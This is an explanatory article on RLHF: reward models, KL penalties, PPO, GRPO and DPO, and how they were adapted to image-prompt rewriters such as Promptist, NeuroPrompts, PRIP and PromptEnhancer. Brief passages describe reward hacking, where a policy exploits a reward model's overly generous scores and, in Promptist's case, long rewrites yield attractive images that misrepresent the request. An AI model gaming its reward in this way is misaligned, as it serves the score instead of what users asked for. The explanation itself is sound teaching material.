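# Reward-model RLHF for prompt rewriting and for detecting unsafe language-model outputs

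## How RLHF works and what changes when the task changes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model toward goals that people can recognise but have trouble writing down. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model acts, a reward function scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An engineer has to write that reward function in advance, and nobody knows how to write one for something like "a good answer to this question". RLHF learns the reward function instead. People compare outputs and say which they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward.

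RLHF grew out of work on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017. Researchers then applied it to text summarisation, and it became famous at the end of 2022 with ChatGPT, which OpenAI said it had trained using RLHF. Developers have also applied all or most of the method to models that are not chatbots, including prompt rewriters and guard models. A prompt rewriter turns a user's prompt into a different one for a second model, such as an image generator. A guard model labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe.

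### The pipeline, in order

Later work copies the recipe that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into a set of models called InstructGPT. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of web text, so it could continue a text but did not reliably answer it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A large model with only this kind of pretraining gives the right name, then continues with unrelated text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling deadline and the numbering of the year 2009. A model that has also been through the later training stages answers in two sentences and stops.

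Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors write example answers, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts.

Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking answers is quicker than writing them, and one ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

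These pairs train the reward model. The team took the SFT model, removed the layer that picks the next word, and trained the rest to output a single number for a prompt and answer. In a test that split the contractors into groups, such models predicted the choices of contractors in their training data 72.4% of the time and of other contractors 69.6% of the time, which is close to how often the contractors agreed with each other.

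Reinforcement learning starts only after this. The model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer to each of 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. These prompts have no human labels, so human judgement reaches the policy at this stage only through the reward model, and any mistake in the reward model becomes part of the training target.

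The recipe spread because of its results. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time.

### From comparisons to scores

People supply choices between answers, while reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer. The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of contests between pairs. It gives every answer a hidden score r and assumes that the gap between two scores fixes the odds of a preference:

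P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model scores answer a at 1.2 and answer b at 0.2. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 in 100 people would choose a. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the labeller's actual choice, which is about 0.31 if the labeller chose a and about 1.31 if the labeller chose b. Training therefore changes the two scores much more if the labeller chose b.

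The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 0.73, so preference scores have no natural zero point. This matters when someone wants to judge an output by its score alone. Ouyang and colleagues set a zero point by shifting all scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

### What the policy maximises

The obvious goal, the highest possible reward, turns out to be a bad one. A reward model has seen a limited range of answers, and outside that range its scores are guesses. A policy that trains long enough against it will find places where the guesses are too generous (reward hacking, in the field's term). RLHF therefore subtracts a charge for moving away from a reference model, normally the SFT model from the first stage:

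maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt and y the output. The term r(x, y) is the reward model's score, which pulls the policy toward outputs that people would probably prefer. In the second term, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the output, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives to it. The logarithm of their ratio, averaged over the policy's own outputs, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the second term is called the KL penalty. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, an output that is eight times as likely under the policy as under the reference model loses 0.1 × log 8, or about 0.21 points of reward. The change is worthwhile only if the reward model scores that output at least that much higher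 than the alternatives.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried a third term, which rewards the policy for still predicting pretraining text well. RLHF had lowered GPT-3's scores on some public language tests, and the extra term reversed most of that drop without lowering the labellers' ratings.

### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, is one way to optimize this objective. It starts from the advantage, which measures how much better an output did than expected for that prompt. PPO makes words more likely if they appear in an output with a positive advantage and less likely if the advantage is negative. To form the expectation, it trains an additional network, the value model, which estimates at every word how much reward is still to come. PPO also caps each update. It divides a word's new probability by the probability the word had when the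 policy wrote the sample, and stops adjusting that word once the ratio has moved past a set margin in the desired direction. With a margin of 0.2, a word in a good answer gets no further boost after its probability has risen by 20%. The cap limits one round of updates, while the KL penalty limits the distance from the starting point over the whole run. A PPO run therefore uses four large networks: the policy, the reward model, the frozen reference and the value model.

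Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which came out of DeepSeek's work on mathematical reasoning, drops the value model. The policy generates several outputs for the same prompt, and each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four outputs earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The policy moves toward the two successes and away from the two failures. If all four outputs earn 1, or all four earn 0, every advantage is 0. (Software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Only the KL penalty then affects the policy, pulling it back toward the reference. GRPO therefore learns from prompts on which the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, and a training set full of easy or hopeless prompts wastes most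 of its computing time.

Dividing by the standard deviation produces the largest individual advantages in groups where nearly all the rewards are the same. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, for example, the one success gets an advantage of about +1.73. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that removes this bias by omitting the division. He also notes a drawback, since a developer may want a hard prompt on which one attempt in many succeeds to count for more.

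Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with both the reward model and the trial and error. It takes pairs of a preferred and a rejected output and adjusts the policy on them directly, with this loss:

−log sigmoid( β · [ log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) ] )

The preferred output is y_w and the rejected one is y_l. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with β times the log-ratio of policy to reference probability in place of the reward. Before training, the policy and reference are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the implied probability of preferring y_w is 0.5. Training raises this probability by increasing the ratio for y_w relative to the ratio for y_l. *Large Language Models* (2026) notes that DPO generates no new answers during fine-tuning, which avoids much of PPO's work. But without new answers, the policy gets no feedback on outputs missing from the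 data. Lambert does not count DPO as a reinforcement-learning algorithm, though it addresses the same optimisation problem.

### A recipe for assistants

This method was developed for one kind of product, a model that answers customers' requests. Ouyang and colleagues wanted the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, and for most of their data, labellers chose the best of several answers to a customer's request. These aims conflict when the request itself is harmful. The team told labellers to favour helpfulness in such cases during training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They left the harder design decision for later work.

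The team also had trouble deciding how to label harm. Early in the project, contractors marked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but the team dropped this question because the answer depended on guesses about how someone would use the text. Toxic sentences, for example, are bad in a customer chatbot but useful as training data for a toxicity detector. The team instead asked narrower questions, such as whether an output contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. Anyone who trains a guard model faces the same problem, because "unsafe" means little until someone writes a policy that defines it.

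### What a new use has to specify

Applying RLHF to another task requires deciding what the policy writes, what gets scored, who or what provides the score, and what limits the policy's drift. For the chat assistant, the answers seemed obvious. The table gives the answers for the usual designs.

| | Chat assistant | Prompt rewriter | Guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the policy writes | An answer for the user | A new prompt for a downstream model | A label, sometimes with reasoning before it |
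| What gets a score | The answer | Mostly the downstream model's output, such as an image | The label, and in some designs the reasoning |
| Who or what supplies the score | A reward model trained on human comparisons | A reward model, a prompted judge, or a check of the final answer | Mostly a check against a known label, sometimes a judge |
| What limits drift | KL penalty toward the SFT model | KL penalty toward the starting rewriter, often with a reward for keeping the user's meaning | KL penalty toward the starting guard model, where the designers keep one |

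In standard RLHF, an episode consists of one prompt, one answer and one score, and the scorer evaluates the answer directly. A prompt rewriter's text first passes through a downstream model, and the scorer evaluates the result. The downstream model, which training usually leaves unchanged, is part of the rewriter's environment, along with the scorer. An image generator run twice on the same prompt makes two different pictures, so the same rewrite can earn two different rewards, which adds noise to the training signal. Rewrites that earn high rewards with one generator may also not work with another.

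In prompt rewriting, drift can also mean moving away from the user's request. The KL penalty discourages strange language by comparing the rewriter with an earlier version of itself, but it doesn't measure whether the rewrite keeps what the user asked for. A rewriter could turn "a dog on a beach" into a fluent, normal prompt for a splendid mountain sunset and incur only a small penalty. Preserving the request requires another safeguard, usually a second component in the reward.

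A guard model is closer to an ordinary classifier, a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories. If it writes only "safe" or "unsafe", the scorer can compare that word with the right answer, and supervised training on the labels may be enough. The case for reinforcement learning is stronger when the guard model reasons in text before it decides. Datasets of labelled prompts rarely include good reasoning, but reinforcement learning doesn't need it, because the policy tries various lines of reasoning and training reinforces those that end in the right label. The KL penalty then applies to a longer text, though Lambert reports that many adaptations of RLHF code for training reasoning models turn the penalty off. Doing so is less risky when the reward comes from matching a correct answer rather than from a learned scorer that the policy can fool.

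### Where the number comes from

Of the four choices, the choice of who or what supplies the score determines how much human feedback remains in the system. Three kinds of reward recur in the literature on rewriters and guard models.

The original form of RLHF uses a reward model trained on human preferences. The model is trained on thousands of human choices between outputs, then scores new outputs without further help from people. It can score outputs on taste, which no rule captures well, but it also picks up the labellers' quirks, often including a preference for long answers.

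A judge reward comes from a general-purpose language model that developers prompt to grade an output, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. Much of its appeal is that it requires no preference data, which is expensive to collect. Lambert reprints a widely used judging prompt that tells the model to avoid position bias and ignore the length of the answers, which suggests that judges can be swayed by both. He adds that these generative judges tend to score below conventional reward models on benchmarks made for testing reward models. People still influence the reward by writing the rubric, but they provide a page of instructions instead of thousands of individual verdicts.

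A label reward doesn't need a reward model. A few lines of code compare the policy's answer with a known correct one and return 1 or 0. Lambert and his co-workers named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in 2024. They had mathematics in mind, where a right answer is hard to guess. But when a safety task has only two possible labels, a random guess earns the reward half the time, regardless of the reasoning that came before it.

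Only the first of these, the reward model trained on human preferences, is RLHF in the strict sense. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) covers only work in which human feedback is "the only source of truth about the objective". A judge reward does not meet that criterion because another model's scores define what counts as good. The label reward is a closer call, since human annotators may well have written the labels and the survey includes many forms of feedback besides comparisons. But those annotators judged the texts in a dataset and never saw the guard model's outputs, so they gave no feedback on its behaviour.

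A reward model can also learn from preferences produced by another AI system, so a paper that uses the term may not involve human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning Enhanced LLMs* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a separate method, reinforcement learning from AI feedback. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) likewise classifies the source of the feedback (human or AI) separately from how the reward is built (by rule or from data).

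PPO and GRPO work with any numerical reward, so the choice of algorithm doesn't show where the reward comes from. Many papers on prompt rewriting and unsafe-text detection therefore keep RLHF's SFT stage, policy updates and often its KL penalty, but replace the model of human preferences with a judge or a label check. For example, a guard model trained with GRPO on a labelled dataset follows most of InstructGPT's procedure but uses no human comparisons.

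## The first full transfer: training a model to rewrite image prompts

In 2022, Stable Diffusion, an openly released text-to-image model, often turned a plain description into a dull image. Experienced users added modifiers to the end of the description, such as an artist's name, a medium or a website known for polished digital art. Finding good modifiers was slow, and those that worked for one version of a model often didn't work for the next.

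In *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (December 2022), Hao, Chi and colleagues at Microsoft Research trained a language model, Promptist, to rewrite image prompts. They followed InstructGPT's recipe closely, with supervised fine-tuning and then PPO with a KL penalty, but they collected no preference comparisons and trained no reward model of their own. They built the reward from two existing scorers.

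The policy is the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, less than a tenth the size of the smaller InstructGPT model described above. Stable Diffusion, the downstream model, stays frozen.

### Building the pairs backwards

Supervised fine-tuning for prompt rewriting requires pairs of plain requests and good rewrites. Ouyang and colleagues paid contractors to write their demonstrations. Hao and colleagues instead collected 90,000 prompts from Lexica, a website of prompts that people had written for image generators, and used these as the rewrites. They then worked backwards from each one to produce the plain request that a novice would have typed.

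One prompt in the collection reads "dieselpunk blue wolf with fuzzy tail, concept art, dramatic, fantasy, pixiv". (Dieselpunk is a retro-futuristic style, and Pixiv is a site for sharing illustrations.) The team derived four novice versions from it:

- The main content alone: "dieselpunk blue wolf with fuzzy tail".
- The main content with a random selection of the modifiers, in this case only "dramatic".
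- The main content in everyday language, as rephrased by OpenAI's text-davinci-002. This version describes a wolf that "looks like it belongs in a dieselpunk setting".
- The entire prompt in everyday language, again by text-davinci-002, which also mentions "a fantasy or dramatic piece of artwork".

All four versions have the same target, so 90,000 prompts yielded 360,000 pairs. A model trained on all four kinds of input earned higher rewards than one trained only on trimmed prompts, including on image captions unlike anything in the Lexica data.

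GPT-2 then learned to produce the target from each input. The team kept a slightly undertrained version because the next stage depends on exploration. PPO can only reinforce rewrites that the policy produces, and a policy that finishes every prompt the same way produces few distinct rewrites to compare.

### The reward, term by term

Let x be the user's prompt and y the rewrite. The reward is:

R(x, y) = [ A(image from y) − A(image from x) ] + min( 20 × S(x, image from y) − 5.6, 0 ) − 0.2 × log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) )

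A is an aesthetic score, S measures how well an image matches a text, and the last term is the KL penalty from the previous section, with a strength of 0.2.

The aesthetic score comes from a predictor that estimates how highly people would rate an image on a scale from 1 to 10. Subtracting the score of the original prompt's image makes rewards comparable across prompts. Without this subtraction, a prompt for a mountain landscape could earn a high reward even if the rewriter had contributed little or nothing. The subtraction doesn't change which rewrite of a given prompt is best, because the expected amount subtracted is the same for every rewrite of that prompt.

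The team measured how well an image matched its text using CLIP, an OpenAI model with one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers. According to *Are metrics measuring what they should?* (2022), CLIP was trained on 400 million images with descriptions from the internet, and learned to make an image's vector more similar to the vector of its own description than to those of other descriptions. CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between the image and text vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

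Real images and their captions score well below 1. *CLIPScore* (2021), which introduced a caption-grading metric based on this measure, multiplies the raw similarity by 2.5 to spread the results more evenly between 0 and 1, which implies that raw similarity usually reaches at most about 0.4. Compared with that maximum, 0.28 is a respectable match. Larger versions of CLIP could have a different range, according to the same paper, so the 0.28 setting would need checking with another scorer.

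Since 5.6 is 20 × 0.28, the relevance term is exactly 0 at a similarity of 0.28, and each drop of 0.01 below that lowers it by 0.2 points. Above 0.28, the "min" holds the term at 0, so a closer match adds nothing to the reward. Hao and colleagues wanted the policy to work on beauty once relevance was good enough. An uncapped term would have kept rewarding more literal pictures, even at the expense of their looks.

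As a hypothetical example, suppose a rewrite of "a dog on a beach" raises the aesthetic score by 0.8, and the new image has a similarity of 0.26 to the original request. The relevance term is 20 × 0.26 − 5.6 = −0.4, so the reward is 0.4 before the KL penalty. With a similarity of 0.22, the relevance term would be −1.2 and the reward −0.4, despite the same aesthetic gain. Similarities of 0.28 and 0.34 would both give a reward of 0.8, because the relevance term is capped at zero.

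Similarity is always measured between the image and the user's prompt x, not the rewrite y. A rewriter that replaced the dog with a mountain sunset would therefore score badly, however well the image matched the rewrite.

The cap applies to each image separately, so a good match can't offset a poor one. Three images with invented similarities of 0.32, 0.28 and 0.24 average 0.28, but their relevance terms are 0, 0 and −0.8, which average about −0.27. The average reward therefore can't be calculated from the average similarity alone. In the team's results, unmodified user prompts from one dataset have an average similarity of 0.28 and an average reward of about −0.3.

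### Safeguards during reinforcement learning

The reinforcement-learning stage needs requests but no finished rewrites, so the team could use much more data. It used 600,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, a gallery of prompts from Stable Diffusion users, 600,000 captions from the COCO image dataset, and 40,000 object labels from ImageNet-21k. It also randomly varied capital letters and full stops to keep the policy from depending on one format.

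Promptist averages its reward over three images per prompt, which reduces the noise from the image generator. To encourage variety, the team generated candidates from the policy using a search method that penalises similarity among them, then picked one at random for the update.

Hao and colleagues found that very long rewrites sometimes led to attractive images that misrepresented the request, especially when the request was as short as an object label. They then set a random limit on each rewrite, between 15 and 75 tokens (words or pieces of words), so that the policy would also explore short rewrites. The problem looks like an early case of reward hacking in a prompt rewriter, and the relevance term alone evidently hadn't prevented it.

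Generating and scoring the images takes a lot of compute. Supervised fine-tuning took three hours on four GPUs, while reinforcement learning took two and a half days on 32.

### What reinforcement learning added

The team tested Promptist on 256 held-out prompts of each kind. The figures below are gains in reward over the user's original prompt, first for the supervised model and then after reinforcement learning.

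| Test prompts | Supervised fine-tuning only | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Lexica, main content | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Lexica, main content with random modifiers | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Lexica, main content rephrased | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Lexica, entire prompt rephrased | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| DiffusionDB | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| COCO captions | 0.28 | 0.48 |

Reinforcement learning helped least on inputs that already looked like expert prompts and much more on everyday sentences and captions. Hao and colleagues attribute this to exploration. The supervised model had learned to imitate Lexica prompts, so it had little left to gain on similar inputs, whereas COCO captions were new to it. During reinforcement learning, the policy could try rewrites for such inputs and learn to favor the ones that scored well.

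The COCO result is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The team calls these captions "out-of-domain", but they are out-of-domain only for the supervised stage, since reinforcement learning used 600,000 captions from the same dataset. Some of the increase from 0.28 to 0.48 may come from training on captions. The rephrased Lexica prompts are better evidence, because reinforcement learning used no Lexica prompts and the gain on fully rephrased ones still more than doubled, from 0.11 to 0.25.

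Pasting the same popular modifiers onto every request would take much less work than training a model. Hao and colleagues tried six such strings. On COCO captions, the original prompts had an average reward of −0.38. The best string, "digital painting, intricate, fantasy", raised it to −0.20, and one of the others lowered it slightly. The supervised model reached −0.10 and Promptist 0.10, so fitting the modifiers to the request seems to matter, at least as these scorers measure it. The best string on COCO also did poorly on DiffusionDB.

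Splitting the reward into its two main parts shows where the improvement came from. These are averages for the DiffusionDB prompts:

| Prompt | Aesthetic score | CLIP similarity to the original request |
|---|---|---|
| User's original | 5.47 | 0.28 |
| Human-engineered | 5.87 | 0.26 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.15 | 0.25 |
| Promptist | 6.26 | 0.26 |

Promptist raised the aesthetic score by 0.79. Supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model to imitate good prompts, accounted for 0.68 of that gain, and reinforcement learning added the other 0.11. Every kind of embellished prompt, including those by human experts, moved the image away from the literal request, but reinforcement learning recovered a little of the lost relevance. Hao and colleagues judged from experience that a similarity of about 0.26 was relevant enough, although their reward starts deducting points below 0.28.

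Promptist's rewrites tend to add style terms to a prompt rather than reword it. For "A rabbit is wearing a space suit", it kept the sentence and added "digital Art", the name of the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski and a reference to ArtStation, a portfolio site for artists. For "The roof is wet from the rain", it appended nine terms, among them "digital painting" and "concept art", which would not suit a user who wanted a photograph. CLIP similarity does little to prevent this, because a painting of a wet roof still matches a caption about a wet roof. The team attributes the added terms to the Lexica prompts, most of which name at least one artist, and lists this as a limitation.

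Until then, the scorers used to train Promptist had also graded it. The team therefore ran a small human evaluation, in which three annotators ranked pairs of images from the original prompt against pairs from the rewrite. The annotators generally preferred the rewrites. They also tended to prefer Promptist's images to those from human-engineered prompts, though by a smaller margin. This is useful independent support for the aesthetic score. But the team reports which images people found more pleasing, which doesn't show how often the images still matched what the user had asked for.

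Hao and colleagues got similar rewards with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of version 1.4. They didn't test Microsoft's Promptist with a substantially different generator, and its catalogue entry, last updated in July 2025, still pairs it with version 1.4.

### Where the human feedback is

Promptist's standard for what looks good comes entirely from the aesthetic predictor. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes how LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, made it. The predictor is a linear model that takes CLIP's vector for an image and estimates how much people would say they like the image, from 1 to 10. Schuhmann chose this design over more complex ones because, to his eye, it ranked images best, even though some others predicted the ratings slightly more accurately.

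Hao and colleagues name only one source for the ratings, a dataset of photographs called Aesthetic Visual Analysis, but the predictor in the code repository they link to was trained on other images too. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced its training data and found that about 60% of the images were photographs from that dataset, 34% were AI-generated and 6% were logos. The photographs came from an online photography contest, where members voted on how good a picture was for a set theme, and a typical photograph had about 200 votes. Most of the AI-generated images and logos had only one rating each, and 50 volunteers supplied 87% of the ratings for the AI-generated images.

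As a result, the predictor strongly favors some genres and styles over others. When Taylor and colleagues ran it on 81,444 works from the online art encyclopedia WikiArt, landscapes, cityscapes and portraits made up 39% of the collection but 73% of the works scoring at least 6.5. The predictor scored 208 of 214 paintings by Edouard Cortès, a French painter of city scenes, at or above that threshold, but only one of 762 works by Picasso. Training against this scorer rewards a policy for pulling an abstract or cubist request toward realism, at least until the relevance penalty outweighs the gain. LAION had also used the predictor to select training images for the first version of Stable Diffusion, so its preferences affected both the generator and the rewriter's reward.

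Promptist therefore uses human judgement only indirectly. People wrote the prompts that it imitates, and other people rated the images on which its aesthetic score is based. None of those raters saw an image made with Promptist's help, and nobody compared one prompt with another. The relevance term uses no ratings, because CLIP learned from captions. Promptist thus falls outside RLHF as Kaufmann and colleagues define it. Hao and colleagues describe their rewards as automatic score functions. They write that direct human feedback would make a better reward, and suggest training a reward model on it.

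### A scorer that learned from choices

A scorer of that kind appeared five months later. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a free web app in which people wrote a prompt, saw two images and chose the one they preferred or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again. This produced 583,747 training examples from 4,375 people, who judged images made from their own prompts.

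The team used these choices to fine-tune a version of CLIP into PickScore, which takes a prompt and an image and returns a single score. The training loss has the same Bradley-Terry form as the loss for InstructGPT's reward model, except that a tie counts as an even split between the two images. PickScore is therefore a reward model in the original sense, unlike the aesthetic predictor.

On new prompts, PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human experts, who were friends and colleagues of the team and didn't know what the user had in mind. Random guessing scored 56.8%, because the scoring rule gives half a point for some ties, and an aesthetics predictor built on CLIP, as Promptist's is, scored the same. This is awkward for Promptist's reward because it suggests that an image's general visual appeal is almost no help in predicting which of two images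 a user will choose. However, Promptist compares an embellished prompt with a bare one, where the difference in polish may be large enough for a cruder scorer to detect, and its three annotators mostly agreed with the reward.

*NeuroPrompts* (Rosenman, Lal and Howard, 2023) uses a rewriter much like Promptist, also trained from GPT-2 with supervised fine-tuning and PPO, but bases the reward on PickScore. The reward is the PickScore of the rewrite's image minus that of the original prompt's image, with both images scored against the user's prompt. Rosenman et al. describe Promptist as an application of RLHF too, and present the reward as one of the main differences between the systems.

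Their data needed less preparation. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 600,000 complete prompts from DiffusionDB, then cut another 400,000 prompts at the first comma to imitate what a beginner would type. The rewriter continues the shortened prompt without changing the user's words.

In the final step, a search procedure called NeuroLogic makes GPT-2 include at least one keyword from each of six lists as it writes. The lists cover style, artist, format, perspective, general quality and mood. Users can choose the keywords or rule some out. If they leave a category blank, the program draws five candidates from its list at random.

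Rosenman and colleagues tested the system on 100,000 further prompts. The shortened prompts had an average aesthetic score of 5.64, and the full human-written ones 5.92. Supervised fine-tuning alone reached 6.02, adding PPO raised this to 6.22, and the keyword search brought it to 6.27. These scores test reinforcement learning more fairly than Promptist's do, because the NeuroPrompts reward was based on people's choices and did not use the aesthetic predictor. The rewrites also did well on PickScore, which is less surprising.

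Rosenman and colleagues report no human evaluation of whether users preferred the pictures. NeuroPrompts also lacks a separate relevance term and relies on PickScore to detect when an image strays from the request. Kirstain and colleagues found that PickScore sometimes scores the more attractive image above the more faithful one. The random keywords add to that risk, because a user who leaves the format field blank may get "courtroom sketch" or "in Mario Kart".

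## Newer reward signals for image-prompt rewriting

Promptist and NeuroPrompts made beginner prompts out of expert ones because real pairs of plain requests and expert rewrites are scarce. Later systems worked around this shortage in other ways. They also changed what the scorer measures, how its scores update the rewriter and, in one case, when the rewriting happens.

### Predicting the image first

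Zhan, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Refinement with Image Pivot for Text-to-Image Generation*, borrowed a method from machine translation. When two languages share few translated texts, a system can translate through a third language that shares many with each. Their rewriter, PRIP, uses an image as the third language, between the user's request and the expert prompt. People need no training to say which of several images they like, and logs from image generators contain huge numbers of images with the prompts that produced them.

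If u is the user's prompt, s the rewrite and v a possible image, the probability of a rewrite is:

R(s|u) = Σ_v D(s|v) × E(v|u)

E is the preference encoder, a 738-million-parameter model that predicts which image the user would like. D is the prompt decoder, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 that generates a prompt to produce that image. The sum covers every possible image, but in practice PRIP uses only the most likely one. The encoder represents this image as 32 vectors that describe its content and style, and the decoder takes these as input, so PRIP never generates the image itself.

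The team first trained the encoder and decoder separately on DiffusionDB, a dataset of prompts that about 10,000 people typed into Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the images they got back. For each prompt, the team chose as the preferred image the one that scored highest on ImageReward, a reward model trained on human preferences. This gave the encoder 300,000 examples. The decoder learned from 900,000 prompts whose images had good CLIP and aesthetic scores.

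Training the two halves separately doesn't account for the fact that an image can correspond to more than one prompt, or that one half's success can depend on the other's, so a reinforcement-learning stage then trains them as one system. PRIP rewrites a user's prompt, and Stable Diffusion makes one set of images from the rewrite and another from the original. ImageReward and a second preference model, HPSv2, score both sets against the user's prompt, and the reward is the difference in scores. PPO then updates only the encoder, since updating the much larger decoder would take too much computation.

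The decoder isn't given the user's words, so it can add things the user didn't ask for. PRIP therefore starts every rewrite with the original prompt and has the decoder continue from there. This keeps the request intact, but the additions can still contradict it. For example, PRIP added "Christchurch, New Zealand", "Hawaiian" and "tropical" to "A billboard posed by the side of a street in a rural town".

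Human annotators compared images for 120 prompts. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, they preferred PRIP's images to those from the unmodified prompts 73% of the time and preferred the latter 6% of the time; the rest were ties. A version of Promptist won 38% of its comparisons with the unmodified prompts and lost 16%. Zhan and colleagues also trained a Promptist-style rewriter on PRIP's own reward, and it won only 40%. Most of PRIP's lead must therefore come from parts of its design other than its better scorers.

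PRIP still needed reinforcement learning to improve on unmodified prompts, which averaged about 0.14 on ImageReward with Stable Diffusion 1.4. It scored 0.12 after supervised training and 0.40 after reinforcement learning with PPO. PPO alone was not enough, since a version whose decoder was trained on prompts without their images reached only 0.05 even after reinforcement learning.

PRIP did even better on SDXL, a stronger image generator it had not been trained with, where annotators preferred its images 82% of the time. The team noticed that Stable Diffusion 1.4 sometimes failed to draw the details PRIP added, while SDXL could. PRIP also compared well with ReFL, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 fine-tuned on ImageReward. ReFL scored slightly higher on ImageReward, but annotators preferred PRIP's images 53% of the time and ReFL's 20%. Feeding PRIP's rewrites to ReFL gave higher automatic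 scores than either method alone.

### Scoring specific failures

ImageReward and HPSv2 give an overall verdict, which can hide particular mistakes. An attractive picture of three dogs might score well even if the user asked for four. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *PromptEnhancer*, built a scorer around mistakes of this kind. They work on Tencent's Hunyuan image models, and their reward model, AlignEvaluator, checks 24 points on which image generators often fail:

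| Category | What AlignEvaluator checks | Example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Negation, an attribute shared by several people or things, pronouns | "A bowl of beef noodles, no scallions" |
| Visual attributes | Number, size, material, facial expression, artistic style | "A picture with four dogs" |
| Actions | Whole-body, hand and animal actions, interactions with and without contact, ongoing states | "A boxer lands a punch on a punching bag" |
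| Relations | Comparison, composition, containment, resemblance, matching attributes to the right person, layout | "A cat made of orange slices" |
| Knowledge and imagination | Famous people and places, impossible scenes | A girl hanging from a giant dandelion above the clouds |
| Text in the image | Wording and position | A poster with "Game of Thrones" at the bottom |

Most of the 24 points concern only whether the image matches the text. For physical contact and for whole-body, hand and animal actions, AlignEvaluator also checks whether bodies and objects have a plausible structure, since a generator can draw a hand holding chopsticks but give it six fingers.

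The team trained AlignEvaluator on a large set of rewritten prompts and images, with a score for each of the 24 points. *PromptEnhancer* doesn't say whether people or another model gave those scores, so readers can't tell how much human judgement the reward contains. It also doesn't explain how the 24 scores become the single number used in reinforcement learning. That number measures how well an image did overall but doesn't identify which point it failed.

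The rewriter is a 7-billion-parameter language model that reasons about the request before writing the new prompt. For example, a user might ask for a woman with a snowboard in front of "the capital of China and the national flower of China". In its reasoning, the rewriter lists the woman's clothes and pose, identifies the capital as Beijing and the flower as the peony, and notes anything the user wants left out. It then states all of this explicitly in the new prompt, so the image model doesn't have to infer it.

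To teach this format, the team needed requests, reasoning and rewrites. It started with 3.26 million images and had a captioning model write short descriptions, which served as imitation user prompts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded these into several detailed rewrites, and wrote the reasoning only after the rewrites were finished. It received the request and the rewrite and had to produce a line of thought leading from one to the other without giving away the result.

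Gemini then filtered out rewrites that lost or changed information. For the remaining examples, the team generated an image from each candidate rewrite, and professional annotators chose the candidate whose image best combined quality with faithfulness to what the user wanted. This left 485,119 examples. The annotation step is the only stage where people clearly judged the results of rewriting, and the rewriter learned to imitate their choices before reinforcement learning began.

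Reinforcement learning uses about 50,000 other prompts, without reference answers. For each prompt, the rewriter produces eight candidates, and the frozen image model, HunyuanImage 2.1, draws an image from each. AlignEvaluator scores every image against the user's original prompt, and GRPO uses the eight scores to train both the rewriter's reasoning and its rewrites. The KL penalty coefficient is 0.001, compared with 0.2 for Promptist, although the two rewards are on different scales.

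The team tested the finished rewriter on its own benchmark of 6,687 English and Chinese prompts, organised around the same 24 points. Accuracy rose by 5.1 percentage points on average and improved on 20 of the 24. These are the largest gains, along with the points that didn't improve:

| Point | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Resemblance, such as a lake shaped like a guitar | +17.3 |
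| Impossible scenes | +17.2 |
| Counting | +15.0 |
| Pronouns | +13.9 |
| Facial expression | +12.0 |
| Matching attributes to the right person | +11.3 |
| Size | 0.0 |
| Interaction with contact | 0.0 |
| Position of text | −0.7 |
| Interaction without contact | −0.9 |

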